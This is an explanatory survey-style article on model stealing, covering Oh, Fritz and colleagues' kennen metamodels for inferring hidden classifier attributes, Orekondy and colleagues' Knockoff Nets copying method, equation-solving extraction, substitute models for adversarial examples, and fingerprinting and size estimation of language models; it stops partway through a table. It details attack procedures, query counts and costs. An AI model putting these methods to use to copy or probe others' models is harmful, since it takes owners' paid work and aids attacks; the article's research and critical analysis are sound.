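# Mario Fritz on model stealing: Knockoff Nets and the reverse engineering of black-box models

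## What can be stolen from a model that only answers queries

Model stealing, or model extraction, means taking something valuable from a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and studying its outputs. The usual target is a model that a company runs on its own servers and charges for by the request. Customers can use the model but cannot see its design, its training data or the learned numbers inside it. Researchers call such a model a black box. Owners keep their models closed because good ones are expensive to build, and because people who know a model's internals can fool it more easily.

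Mario Fritz, a computer scientist in Saarland, Germany, co-wrote two papers on what can be learned from a black-box model by querying it. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), written with Seong Joon Oh, Max Augustin and Bernt Schiele and published at the ICLR conference in 2018, infers hidden facts about a model from its answers. *Knockoff Nets* (2019), written with Tribhuvanesh Orekondy and Schiele, is about training working copies of image classifiers. Fritz and his co-authors on the first paper all worked at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. He left in 2018 for the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, which was his affiliation on the second paper and still lists him on its faculty. He is also an honorary professor at Saarland University and coordinates ELSA, an EU-funded research network on secure and safe AI.

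### A classifier and its answers

Both papers deal with image classifiers, which assign each image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as bird species. In a modern classifier, the image passes through many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the total on, usually after a small adjustment. Training nudges the weights until the outputs match the correct labels on a large set of examples. The trained model consists of the weights and the architecture (the arrangement of the layers), and anyone who has both can run it.

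A query is one input sent to the model. On their conference poster, Orekondy and colleagues give the example of a bird photograph for which the model returns sparrow 0.8, gull 0.1, warbler 0.05 and junco 0.02, with the remainder spread over the other species. The full list of probabilities, one for each class, adds up to 1 and is called the probability vector. Some services return only the top label, "sparrow". That is enough for most customers, but it gives a thief far less information than the full vector, which also shows that the model rates gull as twice as likely as warbler.

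### Three kinds of theft

Suppose a company sells access to this bird classifier, and an intruder breaks into the company's servers and copies the weight file. Without sending the company any queries, the intruder can then run the model for free, train it further for another purpose, and calculate exactly how its output would change if any pixel changed.

An outsider without access to a company's servers can send pictures to its image classifier, study the answers and infer that the model is a ResNet (a family of deep image classifiers) trained with Adam (a common algorithm for adjusting weights). Facts like these, along with the choice of training data, are what Oh and colleagues call model attributes. To predict them, they built a metamodel, a classifier that takes another model's answers as its input. Knowing the attributes does not give the outsider a working classifier, but the company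 may have paid a lot to find some of them. According to Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, the search for a good architecture and good training settings often costs more than training the final model. The attributes also make the classifier easier to attack, since tricks that fool one ResNet tend to work on others.

A different outsider doesn't care how the model works. He collects photographs, sends them to the model, stores the answers and trains his own model on the pairs. His model will have different weights and may have a different architecture, but it does the same job. Orekondy and colleagues call this functionality stealing. They call the black box the victim model and the copy a knockoff, and they made a reasonable knockoff of an image-analysis service for as little as $30. The outsider can then cancel his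 subscription or set up a rival service. AI companies and governments now report large-scale copying of this sort against language models.

The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) draws its main distinction slightly differently, between stealing a model's exact properties and stealing its approximate behaviour. Exact properties include weights, architecture and training settings. This grouping makes sense for comparing attack methods, but it puts an attacker who has the weights in the same category as one who knows only that the model is a ResNet. The two can do very different things with what they have stolen.

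No number of queries can reveal the exact weights of most modern networks because, as Jagielski and colleagues explain, many different sets of weights produce identical answers. A standard unit passes on positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights and bias that feed into its total, and halving the weights on its outgoing connections, leaves the network's answers exactly the same. Swapping the order of units within a layer also changes nothing. An outsider can therefore recover, at most, one of the many networks that give the same answers as the original.

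For practical purposes that would be as good as the original, but it can still be infeasible. The same paper constructs two-layer networks, 3k units wide, that take on the order of p^k queries to extract, where p is the number of values each input can take. With 8-bit pixels p is 256, so a layer of just 30 units takes roughly 10^24 queries. These networks are contrived to return zero almost everywhere, and the attacker has to find the tiny region where they don't. The theorem therefore rules out a method that always works but has little bearing on typical models. Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights of two-layer networks, up to rewritings of the kind just described, from inputs and outputs alone.

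### Distillation

An outsider who trains a copy on the victim's answers without the owner's agreement is using distillation, the same technique companies routinely use to compress their own large models into smaller ones. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave it that name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015).

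It works well because of the probability vector. In ordinary training, the penalty for the sparrow photograph is −log q(sparrow), where q is the probability that the student gives to a class. Only the correct class counts. In distillation the penalty becomes

−0.8 log q(sparrow) − 0.1 log q(gull) − 0.05 log q(warbler) − …

so that every image also teaches the student which species look alike.

The 2015 paper measured how much this helps on a speech recogniser. Trained on the full data set, the model labelled 58.9% of short slices of test audio correctly. Trained on 3% of the data with single correct labels, it reached only 44.5%. Trained on the same 3% with the probabilities from a teacher model that had learned from all the data, it reached 57.0%. This is useful to a thief, since the teacher's answers pass on much of what the owner needed the other 97% to learn. But 3% of that data set was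 about 20 million examples, all from the teacher's own training data, and a thief usually has neither that many examples nor access to the training data. Orekondy and colleagues therefore treat distillation as the special case of functionality stealing in which the copier knows the task, the data and the teacher.

### Accuracy and fidelity

There are two ways to judge a copy, and they can pull apart. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the victim, mistakes included. Imagine ten test images on which the victim gets the first eight right and the last two wrong, and three copies of it:

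| | Images 1–2 | Images 3–8 | Images 9–10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | right | right | wrong | 80% | – |
| Copy A | right | right | same wrong answers | 80% | 100% |
| Copy B | wrong | right | right | 80% | 60% |
| Copy C | right | right | right | 100% | 80% |

Copies A and B are as accurate as the victim, but B gives a different answer from the victim on four images out of ten. Copy C is more accurate than the victim, so it can't be a perfect imitation. Unless the victim never errs, no copy can have both perfect accuracy and perfect agreement with the victim.

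The measure that matters depends on what the thief wants. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft, which aims to get a useful model without paying for it, from reconnaissance, which uses the copy to prepare an attack on the victim. A thief who wants to identify birds for free should prefer copy C, while one who wants to find the victim's weak spots needs copy A. Oliynyk and colleagues also point out that a thief can check fidelity on any images by querying the victim again, but must know the right answers to check accuracy.

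High fidelity on one set of images also doesn't guarantee high fidelity on another. Two models may agree on every ordinary photograph but disagree on blurred or doctored ones. Agreement on every possible input, which Jagielski and colleagues call functional equivalence, is a much stronger condition than the 100% in the table.

### Solving for the parameters

Oliynyk and colleagues trace query-based theft to a 2005 attack by Lowd and Meek on simple linear classifiers, which needed at least 11 queries for each weight. Such theft became a practical worry in 2016, when Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues examined the paid prediction services that Amazon, Google and others were then launching, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*.

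A simple attack on logistic regression, one of the most common models for yes-or-no questions, needs only school algebra. The model multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability p. An attacker can recover the total by computing ln(p/(1−p)). Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and b, so a model with d features takes d+1 queries. With two features, for example, querying (0, 0) might return 0.5, so b is 0. Querying (1, 0) returns 0.73, so the first weight is about 1. Querying (0, 1) returns 0.27, so the second weight is about −1. These three queries recover the whole model.

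Across six data sets, two of them synthetic, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most to extract a model. At Google's prices, this cost less than ten cents, regardless of how much data the model had been trained on. For decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of questions, they used the confidence value to identify the path an input had taken, and varied one feature at a time to see where the value changed. On Amazon and BigML, they used between 650 and 4,013 queries to extract models that matched the originals on every tested input. The researchers had trained the target models in these tests themselves, in their own accounts.

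Tramèr and colleagues also attacked small neural networks with a single hidden layer of 20 units, so Oh and colleagues are not quite fair in describing this work as dealing with non-neural models. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries gave a copy that agreed with the original on 98.2% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised the agreement to 99.96%. But the equations for a network are no longer linear, and the solver can settle on a wrong solution. The number of queries also grows with the number of parameters, and a deep image classifier has millions.

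The attacker in this work needs no training data and can send random, meaningless inputs. He must know the type of model to know which equations to write down, although the researchers also began working on ways to infer the type when a service kept it hidden. He also relies on precise probabilities. With labels alone, the attacks still matched the target on more than 99% of inputs but took up to 100 times as many queries. When Orekondy and colleagues tried the approach in their own experiments, it did no better than chance.

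### Substitutes for crafting adversarial examples

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes copying a model in order to craft adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly to a human, so that a model misclassifies them. In the paper's illustration, two photographs of a stop sign look identical to a person, but a classifier labels one of them as a yield sign. The usual way to make such an example is to work out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, and then shift every pixel a little in that direction. This calculation requires the model's weights. An attacker who doesn't have them can train a substitute model and craft the examples against that. These often fool the target too.

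The target was a classifier of handwritten digits hosted by the company MetaMind, and the attacker could see only the labels it returned. The attacker started with 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, had the target label them, and trained a substitute model on the results. The attacker then shifted each image in the direction in which the substitute's output changed fastest, sent the new images to the target for labels, and trained the substitute again. Each round doubled the collection, which reached 6,400 images after six rounds. A second run started with 150 images from a standard test set.

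The substitutes classified only 67% and 81% of test digits correctly, against about 95% for the target. Yet at the strongest setting reported for this target, 79% and 84% of the adversarial examples made with them fooled it. The attack changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Papernot and colleagues report that people could still read the digits. In a test with traffic signs, the least accurate substitute worked about as well as the others. Accuracy was therefore a poor guide here to how useful a copy would be. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences, likewise reports that copies made to produce adversarial examples are much less accurate than copies made to perform the victim model's task.

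This attacker doesn't need probabilities, but must know the task and have some typical images to start from. Orekondy and colleagues count that as partial access to the kind of data the victim model was trained on. That description fits the run that started with test-set images better than the one that started with trackpad drawings.

The attacker must also choose an architecture for the substitute without knowing the target's. Papernot and colleagues concluded that this choice has a limited effect, but their results leave room for doubt. They tested substitutes with nine architectures against a target they had trained themselves, and the share of adversarial examples that fooled the target ranged from 43% to 76%. The share was highest for the substitute with the same architecture as the target.

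## Working out a model's hidden design from its answers

The attacker in Papernot and colleagues' work had to guess the target's architecture. Oh and colleagues wanted to predict it instead. They treated the problem as ordinary classification, except that each example is a model rather than an image. The attacker trains many models whose attributes he knows, records their answers to a set of queries, and trains a metamodel to predict the attributes from the answers. Then he sends the same queries to the black box and gives its answers to the metamodel.

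### A data set of classifiers

They worked with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because a good MNIST classifier takes only five minutes to train. All their classifiers shared a basic structure of two to four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by two to four fully connected layers and a final layer that outputs ten probabilities.

They varied 12 attributes within this skeleton. Eight concern the architecture, such as the number of layers, the size of the filters, and whether the network uses max pooling (keeping only the largest value in each small patch) or dropout (switching off random units during training). Two more are the training algorithm and the batch size (the number of examples processed between weight updates). The last two are how much of MNIST the classifier trained on and which part. Each classifier trained on the full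 60,000 images, one of two halves, or one of four quarters.

These options allow 18,144 combinations, and training can start from any of 1,000 random seeds. Oh and colleagues trained 10,000 of the 18 million possible models, which took 40 GPU days. They discarded those with accuracy below 98%, leaving 8,582. Adding ensembles, each combining several classifiers that differed only in their seeds, brought the collection to 11,282. They used 5,000 of these to train the metamodel and another 1,000 as black boxes.

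With 100 query images and ten probabilities for each, the metamodel receives 1,000 numbers. It is a small neural network with 12 outputs, one for each attribute, and its training objective is

min over θ of E_{f∼F} [ Σₐ L( mₐ( f(x¹), …, f(x¹⁰⁰); θ ), yₐ ) ]

Here f is a classifier drawn from the training collection F, and f(x¹) is its probability vector for the first query image. The metamodel, with weights θ, predicts mₐ for attribute a, whose true value is yₐ. L is the logarithmic penalty ordinarily used to train classifiers. Training adjusts θ to minimize the total penalty over the 12 attributes, averaged across the training classifiers.

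### Fixed queries and crafted ones

Oh and colleagues named their methods kennen, which means "to know" in German and "to dig out" in Korean. The version just described is kennen-o, where the o stands for output. Its queries are ordinary digits picked at random, and the choice of digits makes little difference.

In kennen-i, the attacker instead crafts the input and uses no separate metamodel. He starts with a picture of a digit and adjusts its pixels until his own classifiers label it "1" if they use max pooling and "0" if they don't. He then sends the picture to the black box and reads the label. This gave the right answer about max pooling 94.8% of the time. To adjust the pixels, he needs the weights of his own classifiers but not those of the black box. The drawbacks are that each attribute needs its own picture, a digit classifier's label can distinguish at most ten values, and the pictures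 look odd enough for an owner to notice.

The third method, kennen-io, combines the two. It alternates between optimising 100 query images and optimising the metamodel. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for some of the attributes, weighting each attribute's possible values equally.

| Attribute | Chance | kennen-o | kennen-i | kennen-io |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 50.0 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 99.5 |
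| Dropout | 50.0 | 94.6 | 77.0 | 95.8 |
| Training algorithm | 33.3 | 71.8 | 45.7 | 79.3 |
| Batch size | 33.3 | 50.4 | 37.0 | 54.3 |
| Part of MNIST used | 14.3 | 90.0 | 29.3 | 95.6 |
| Single model or ensemble | 50.0 | 54.0 | 46.5 | 60.2 |
| Average of all 12 | 34.9 | 73.4 | 52.7 | 80.1 |

Oh and colleagues don't claim to fully explain why a classifier's output for a handwritten 7 should depend on its training algorithm, but when they plotted the outputs, they found that networks with dropout formed clusters, as did those trained with the RMSprop algorithm. The metamodel confused two layers with three more often than two with four, which suggests that it had learned something related to depth and not just quirks of individual networks.

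### When the black box returns less

These results for kennen-o and kennen-io depend on full probability vectors. When the black box returned only a ranking of the ten digits, the average for kennen-o fell from 73.4% to 69.7%. It was 54.4% when the black box returned only the least likely digit, and 39.5% when it returned only the most likely one.

The last figure is barely above the 34.9% expected from chance. Every classifier in the collection gets at least 98% of digits right, so they nearly all give the same top label whatever their design. Oh and colleagues write that 100 single-label answers already reveal a great deal. That fairly describes the result for the least likely digit, but an ordinary service returns the most likely one. Adding the second most likely digit to the answer helped a lot, and each further digit helped less.

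Returning only the top label defeats kennen-o but is not a sufficient defence, because kennen-i needs only top labels and averaged 52.7% with one crafted picture per attribute. A picture designed to make classifiers disagree reveals more about a model's design than 100 ordinary digits on which they agree.

### Black boxes unlike the training models

In the tests so far, the division between training models and black boxes was random. A black box could therefore have the same 12 attributes as one of the training models, or even be an ensemble that contained one. Oh and colleagues also ran harder tests in which the black boxes had attribute values that the metamodel had never met. They scored these on the remaining attributes, using a normalised accuracy:

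normalised accuracy = (accuracy in the harder test − chance) / (accuracy in the random test − chance) × 100%

In the hardest one, the training models used the algorithms SGD or Adam with batches of 64 or 128, while the black boxes used RMSprop with batches of 256. For the other ten attributes, chance is 35.2% and kennen-io averaged 82.8% in the random test. Its normalised accuracy was 70%, which implies a raw accuracy of about 68.5%:

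(68.5 − 35.2) / (82.8 − 35.2) = 33.3 / 47.6 ≈ 70%

In the hardest test, kennen-io kept 70% of its advantage over chance and kennen-o kept 64%. In the other tests, kennen-io kept between 81% and 92%. These are good results, but the black boxes were still similar to the training models. They had the same basic architecture, differed in one or two respects, and were all trained on MNIST.

### Larger classifiers and adversarial examples

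Oh and colleagues then tested kennen-o on classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Training thousands of these classifiers would have taken too much computation, so they downloaded 19 existing ones from five architecture families: SqueezeNet, VGG, VGG with batch normalisation, ResNet and DenseNet. In each trial they held out one network from each family as a black box and trained kennen-o on the other 14. It identified the right family 90.4% of the time with 100 queries and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% by chance.

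This test was much smaller than the one on digits, and the metamodel only had to choose among five families it had been trained on. SqueezeNet may also have been easy to spot, since its two networks got about 42% of images wrong and none of the others got more than 31% wrong.

Since adversarial examples tend to carry over within a family, the next experiment measured what this knowledge is worth to an attacker. Oh and colleagues compared how often their target networks misclassified altered images, depending on what the attacker knew:

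| What the attacker knows | Images misclassified |
|---|---|
| Nothing; uses one network from each family | 82.2% |
| Family predicted by kennen-o | 85.7% |
| True family | 86.2% |
| The target's weights | 100% |

The networks misclassified about 31% of the images before any alteration. Predicting the network's family raised the attacker's success rate by 3.5 points, about a fifth of the gap between an attacker who knows nothing about the network and one who has its weights. Most of the benefit came with ResNet and DenseNet targets. On SqueezeNet, examples made with all five families fooled the network more often than those made with SqueezeNet alone.

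Oh and colleagues suggest in their abstract that it is hard to draw a line between white-box models, whose internals are open to inspection, and black-box ones. Their digit experiments support a modest version of this claim, since they show that an owner who exposes full probabilities can't assume that the architecture and training choices stay secret. But in the attack results, the line between having a model's weights and not having them remained quite clear. Even an attacker who knew the true family but lacked the weights reached only 86.2%, so a perfect metamodel would have added just half a point.

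### The training-data objection

The main objection is that the metamodel needs models trained on the same data as the target. An attacker who knows that a black box was trained on MNIST can train thousands of MNIST classifiers, but the training data of a commercial model is usually secret.

In *DREAM*, first released in 2023, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured how much kennen's accuracy falls when the target model was trained on a different style of image. Their data set contained photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of thing. After training on cartoon classifiers, kennen's metamodel predicted the attributes of another cartoon classifier with about 80% accuracy. For classifiers trained on photographs or sketches, accuracy fell to about 40%, roughly the same as chance (39.8%).

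Their remedy is to train the attacker's models on several kinds of data that share the target's classes. One network converts the models' answers into a shorter list of features. A second group of networks learns to identify from those features which kind of data a model was trained on, and the first network is penalised whenever they succeed. Ideally, the features then carry information about the attributes but not the data, and the metamodel uses them to predict the attributes.

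This helped but did not restore the original results. When none of the training models used the target's kind of data, DREAM averaged 49% to 52% for the photographs, cartoons and sketches, and 48% to 57% for four sets of handwritten digits. A version of kennen-o with the same mixed training data scored 43% to 50%. For cartoon classifiers, DREAM averaged 48.7%, and its margin over chance was roughly a fifth of kennen's with the right data. The attacker must still know the target's classes and receive its probabilities. Training the 13,000 models took about 45 GPU days.

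Li and colleagues found a use for attributes that matters more than a few extra adversarial examples. They used DREAM to choose the architecture for a copy of a digit classifier, a case of functionality stealing. The victim model was 86.4% accurate. The copy reached 62.8%, compared with 45.9% for a copy with a random architecture and 68.5% for one with the victim's own. Rough knowledge of the design recovered most of the accuracy lost by not knowing it, though the test covered only one data set and one copying method.

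### Identifying language models

In a 2019 book chapter with the same title as their paper, Oh and colleagues presented their work as a way to diagnose models that one can only query. Researchers now do this with language models, often to check whether a reseller is providing the model it advertises, and call it fingerprinting. According to *AdaptPrint* (2026), a fingerprint comes from a model's own characteristics, whereas a watermark is usually a signal added deliberately.

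One-word answers can be enough to identify a language model. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, put requests such as "Name a smell" to 94 models and counted how often each model gave each answer. To identify an unknown model, Parikh finds the one whose past answers make the new ones most probable. With forty answers, this method identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance. A digit classifier's top label reveals much less because nearly every classifier gives the right one, whereas a request to name a smell has no right answer, so the response reflects the model's habits. A hidden instruction added by the provider lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

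Parikh also checked 96 services offering open models, whose weights anyone can download. All but four matched the model they advertised, and one advertised as Llama 4 Maverick was Gemma 4. Identifying a closed model gives an outsider only its name. If the model is open, he can also download and examine its weights, which gives him far more than kennen could, though the service may run them in altered form.

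This method also requires samples from the model itself. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, tried something closer to the ImageNet test, assigning each of 165 language models to a family by comparing its single-token answers with those of the other models. This was correct 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Kennen-o reached 90.4% on ImageNet, where chance was about the same, but the ImageNet networks had all learned from the same images and returned full probabilities. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, could even tell from a model's text which software and hardware it was running on, because small rounding differences affect the wording.

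### Estimating the size of language models

Other researchers estimate attributes that developers of closed models keep secret, especially the number of parameters. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with the model's width, d, which is how many internal numbers it uses to compute a score for every possible next token. However many prompts one tries, the scores can vary in only d independent directions, so counting the directions reveals d. Services now typically disclose a probability only for the token they return, so Ellis and colleagues repeat thousands of strange prompts, up to a million times each, until they have probabilities for the same tokens under many prompts. They estimate depth from the time the model takes to process long inputs.

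On 32 open models with at most 30 billion parameters, which the researchers ran themselves, the average error was 23% for width and about 53% for depth and parameter count, even leaving out the smallest models for the latter two. With a 53% error, a 40-layer model could be estimated to have 19 or 61 layers. The attack also took about 400 billion tokens for a typical target, so few attackers would find it worthwhile.

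Asking a model about obscure facts is a cheaper way to estimate its size. A model can't deduce the year a minor museum opened, so it has to store the fact in its weights, and larger models store more such facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 of these questions and used 93 open models to work out how a model's score relates to its parameter count. The resulting estimates have a 90% range of about a factor of three either way, so for an estimate of 300 billion parameters the range is about 100 to 900 billion.

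Like the method of Oh and colleagues, this one uses models with known attributes to infer those of a black box, and it faces the same objection about training data. A model may answer more factual questions correctly because it is larger or because its training data covered those facts more. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tries to avoid this problem by using texts that every developer has probably trained on, such as *Alice in Wonderland*. The more accurately a model continues passages from them, the larger it probably is. Nikolić calibrated the method on 19 open models and obtained lower bounds on size that held for all 16 open models of a different design. The method also gives bounds for 21 closed models, but outsiders can't check those because the companies rarely publish the true sizes.

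## Knockoff Nets: copying what a model does

Working out a model's family or size doesn't give an outsider a model that can classify images. Orekondy and colleagues instead tried to build a working copy, largely ignoring the original's design. They judge a knockoff by how well it does the victim's task on the victim's test images, which the attacker never sees.

### What the attacker has and lacks

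The attacker can't see the victim's design or training data, and doesn't even know what its classes mean. When he queries the bird classifier, he gets 200 numbers and can see that the 117th is 0.8, but not that the 117th class is a sparrow. He can still train a copy whose 117th output behaves the same way, and name the outputs later by showing the copy some birds he recognises.

The attacker has a large collection of public photographs and gets a full probability vector for every image he pays to send. He also starts from a network that someone else trained on ImageNet, which helps a great deal.

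The images he sends, paired with the victim's answers, make up the transfer set. He trains the ImageNet network on it to minimise the cross-entropy

L = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

where pₖ is the probability that the victim gives to class k and qₖ is the knockoff's. This is the distillation penalty from the sparrow example, and it is smallest when the two models give the same probabilities. True labels appear nowhere in it, so the knockoff picks up the victim's mistakes along with everything else.

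The attack differs from ordinary distillation in its choice of images. Many of the photographs have nothing to do with the victim's task, and the victim's answers to them can look like nonsense. For example, ImageNet has no category for tomatoes, yet Orekondy and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph that their general-object classifier labeled a tomato with 0.96 probability.

An experiment in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (Zhang, Fang and Shi, 2021) helps explain why such answers are still useful. The victim sorted small pictures of clothing into ten classes. The researchers removed every ankle boot from the query images, and the copy still recognised 92.9% of ankle boots. When they removed every picture to which the victim gave more than a 10% chance of being an ankle boot, the copy recognised 86.0%. It had learned about boots from small changes in the boot probability across shirts,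 bags and other shoes. But when they did the same for eight of the ten classes, the copy recognised only 16.9% of the missing items.

### Choosing what to send

The simplest strategy is to draw images at random. This wastes queries if, say, a bird classifier receives thousands of photographs of dogs. Orekondy and colleagues therefore also tried an adaptive strategy, which uses the labels that come with the attacker's own images, such as ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The attacker keeps a score H(z) for each category z and picks the next category with probability

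π(z) = e^H(z) / Σ e^H(z′)

where the sum runs over all the categories. He sends a few images from the chosen category, calculates a reward r from the answers, and compares it with the recent average r̄. With a step size α, the scores change as follows:

- chosen category: H(z) increases by α(r − r̄)(1 − π(z))
- every other category: H(z′) decreases by α(r − r̄)π(z′)

A category with an above-average reward therefore becomes more likely to be chosen again. In practice, Orekondy and colleagues arranged the categories in a tree and made this choice at each branch.

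These formulas differ from the printed ones in two places. The preprint leaves out the exponential in the denominator of π, and the conference version restores it. Both versions increase the scores of the other categories after a good reward, whereas the standard algorithm the paper cites decreases them. With two equally likely categories, the printed rule would then raise both scores by the same amount, and the attacker would learn nothing. The experiments did produce sensible preferences, so the printed rule is probably a misprint.

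The reward can combine certainty, diversity and loss. Certainty is the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities, which is 0.7 for the sparrow photograph. A large gap suggests that the image resembles the victim's training data. The diversity reward rises when the victim gives more probability to classes that have been rare in its recent answers, which keeps the attacker from repeatedly sending sparrows. The loss reward is the cross-entropy between the victim's answer and the current knockoff's, so it favours images on which the knockoff still differs from the victim.

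Rewarding certainty is unusual, because researchers who choose examples for human experts to label often prefer those a model is least sure about. In Knockoff Nets, those were mostly irrelevant images, and rewarding uncertainty worked less well.

### Four copied classifiers

Orekondy and colleagues trained four victims themselves. The victims and the main knockoffs were all 34-layer ResNets that started from ImageNet weights. The table shows the results after 60,000 queries with ImageNet photographs. The ratio is the random knockoff's accuracy divided by the victim's.

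| Victim's task | Classes | Classes also in ImageNet | Victim's accuracy | Random knockoff | Ratio | Adaptive knockoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 256 | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% | 0.96 | 76.2% |
| Bird species | 200 | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% | 0.89 | 69.7% |
| Indoor scenes | 67 | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% | 0.89 | 69.9% |
| Eye disease in retina scans | 5 | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 0.82 | 44.6% |

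The bird classifier is the most impressive case. It was trained on about 6,000 photographs, which even expert birdwatchers find hard to collect and label. The attacker needed no labelled birds, yet the copy identified 68.0% of the test birds correctly, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Only two of the 200 species have their own category in ImageNet.

That 1% overlap makes the copying look a little harder than it was. Orekondy and colleagues call it a lower bound because, for instance, it doesn't count ImageNet's single hummingbird category as a match for the three hummingbird species in the bird data. ImageNet also contains many other birds. Of the 30 categories the adaptive strategy favoured most when copying this victim, 16 were birds, including jays, robins and albatrosses.

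The retina classifier shows how these ratios can flatter a copy. It grades scans on a five-point scale, and the test set has 200 scans of each grade, so guessing gets 20%. A useless copy would still have a ratio of 20/58.1, or 0.34. Subtracting chance from both figures, as Oh and colleagues did for their metamodels, gives

(47.7 − 20) / (58.1 − 20) = 27.7 / 38.1 ≈ 0.73

instead of 0.82. For the bird classifier the same correction changes almost nothing, because chance is so low.

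The choice of public images made little difference. Replacing ImageNet with OpenImages, a collection of photographs from Flickr, changed the ratios by at most 0.04. But the images have to be varied. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) used retina scans to copy classifiers of other kinds of images, and the copies were between 3.9% and 41.9% accurate.

The adaptive strategy helped most when the attacker's collection included the victim's own training images among 2.2 million others. It found them quickly, and the bird knockoff needed 10,000 queries to reach the accuracy that random choice reached with 60,000. Few attackers will have such a collection. With ImageNet alone, the strategy raised accuracy by 0.8 to 3.4 points on three victims but lowered it by 3.1 points on retina scans, so the paper is wrong to state that it improved accuracy consistently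 for every victim. The retina classifier was confident about every image it received, relevant or not, so the certainty reward gave the attacker little information about which images to send.

### The $30 copy

Orekondy and colleagues also copied an unnamed commercial service that returns characteristics of the faces in a photograph. Services of this kind charged $1 to $2 per thousand queries, so $30 would buy 15,000 to 30,000 queries. The paper's plots run to 30,000, which fits the lower price. The knockoffs reached 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy.

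Unlike the attacker in the laboratory tests, this one knew what the outputs meant and knew to send only pictures of faces, since the service returns nothing useful for other pictures. The $30 also leaves out the cost of computing and of the attacker's time.

The accuracy figures of 0.76 to 0.82 also need some care, because they partly measure fidelity to the service. Nobody outside the company had its test data, so Orekondy and colleagues ran about 5,000 images through the service and screened its answers by hand to get the correct labels. If the screening missed a mistake, a copy that repeated it was marked correct. The figures are still good evidence that the method works on a model the researchers had not built, at a price almost anyone could pay.

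### How much depends on a shared starting point

Atli and colleagues repeated the attack on three of the four original tasks and added two more, using 100,000 ImageNet queries for each. Their results for general objects (72.2%, against 74.6% for the victim) and birds (70.9% against 77.2%) were slightly better for the attacker than the original results. The retina copy did worse, at 53.5% against 71.1%. Atli's team attributed this to the different outputs of their own victim model, but they also tested on about 21,000 scans where the original study used 1,000, so the two retina results are hard to compare.

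They then changed the victim model. A traffic-sign classifier that started from ImageNet weights was 98.1% accurate, and its knockoff reached 94.8%. A five-layer traffic-sign classifier they trained from scratch was 91.5% accurate, but its knockoff reached 54.5%, just under 0.6 of the victim's accuracy. For a classifier of animals and vehicles, this ratio also fell, from 0.93 to 0.73.

Several things changed at once in this comparison, including the architecture and the training algorithm. Architecture alone is unlikely to be the cause, because a knockoff from a different family, VGG, still reached 90.1% against the pretrained traffic-sign victim. More likely, the attack works best when the victim and knockoff start from the same public weights.

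Zhang and colleagues tested how a knockoff's starting weights affect its accuracy. They copied a general-object classifier with 10,000 queries, using images from the victim's own data set. A knockoff that started from ImageNet weights reached 78.1%, almost equal to the victim's 78.4%. One that started from random weights reached 20.1%. More queries can make up for random starting weights, but it takes many. After a million queries, a copy of an ImageNet classifier that started from random weights reached 77.8%, against 84.5% for the victim.

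So the attacker may already have much of what the knockoff "steals". He starts with a network that can tell feathers from fur, and uses the victim's answers to train it to sort images into the victim's classes. He is still stealing something valuable, because the owner paid experts for that sorting. But we can infer little from the headline ratios about how well the attack would work on a model whose owner trained it from scratch, or in a field with no good public model.

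Pretraining may also be why the knockoff's architecture seemed to matter little. Orekondy and colleagues found that a ResNet could copy a VGG about as well as a VGG could copy a ResNet, and that larger knockoffs generally did better. They concluded that an attacker who wants only the functionality can skip the kind of reverse engineering that Oh and colleagues did. But Li and colleagues found that the right architecture made a large difference in copying a digit classifier.

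Results from Zhang and colleagues also support this. They copied three small clothing classifiers using random noise as queries and no pretrained weights. A copy of the network LeNet reached 62.6% when it was also a LeNet, and about 25% or less when it used another architecture. They conclude that a matching architecture is not reliably the best choice, although it was in all three of these tests. Inferring the victim's design may therefore be most useful to an attacker who has no pretrained network.

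### Answers cut to a single label

A model's owner can reveal less by returning shorter answers. Orekondy and colleagues tested this on the general-object classifier with up to 40,000 queries. When the victim returned only its top label, the knockoff kept 76% to 84% of the accuracy it had with full probability vectors. It kept 91% with the two highest probabilities and 96% with the five highest. Rounding every probability to two decimal places lowered its accuracy by about 1%. They concluded that shorter answers have a minimal effect on the attack, which is fair for rounding but understates the effect of returning only the top label.

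Atli and colleagues report a much larger loss, but they divide by the victim's accuracy rather than the full-answer knockoff's. The last column of this table converts their results to the original paper's scale.

| Victim's task | Classes | Knockoff with full answers | Knockoff with labels only | Labels only ÷ full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 256 | 68.5% | 41.9% | 0.61 |
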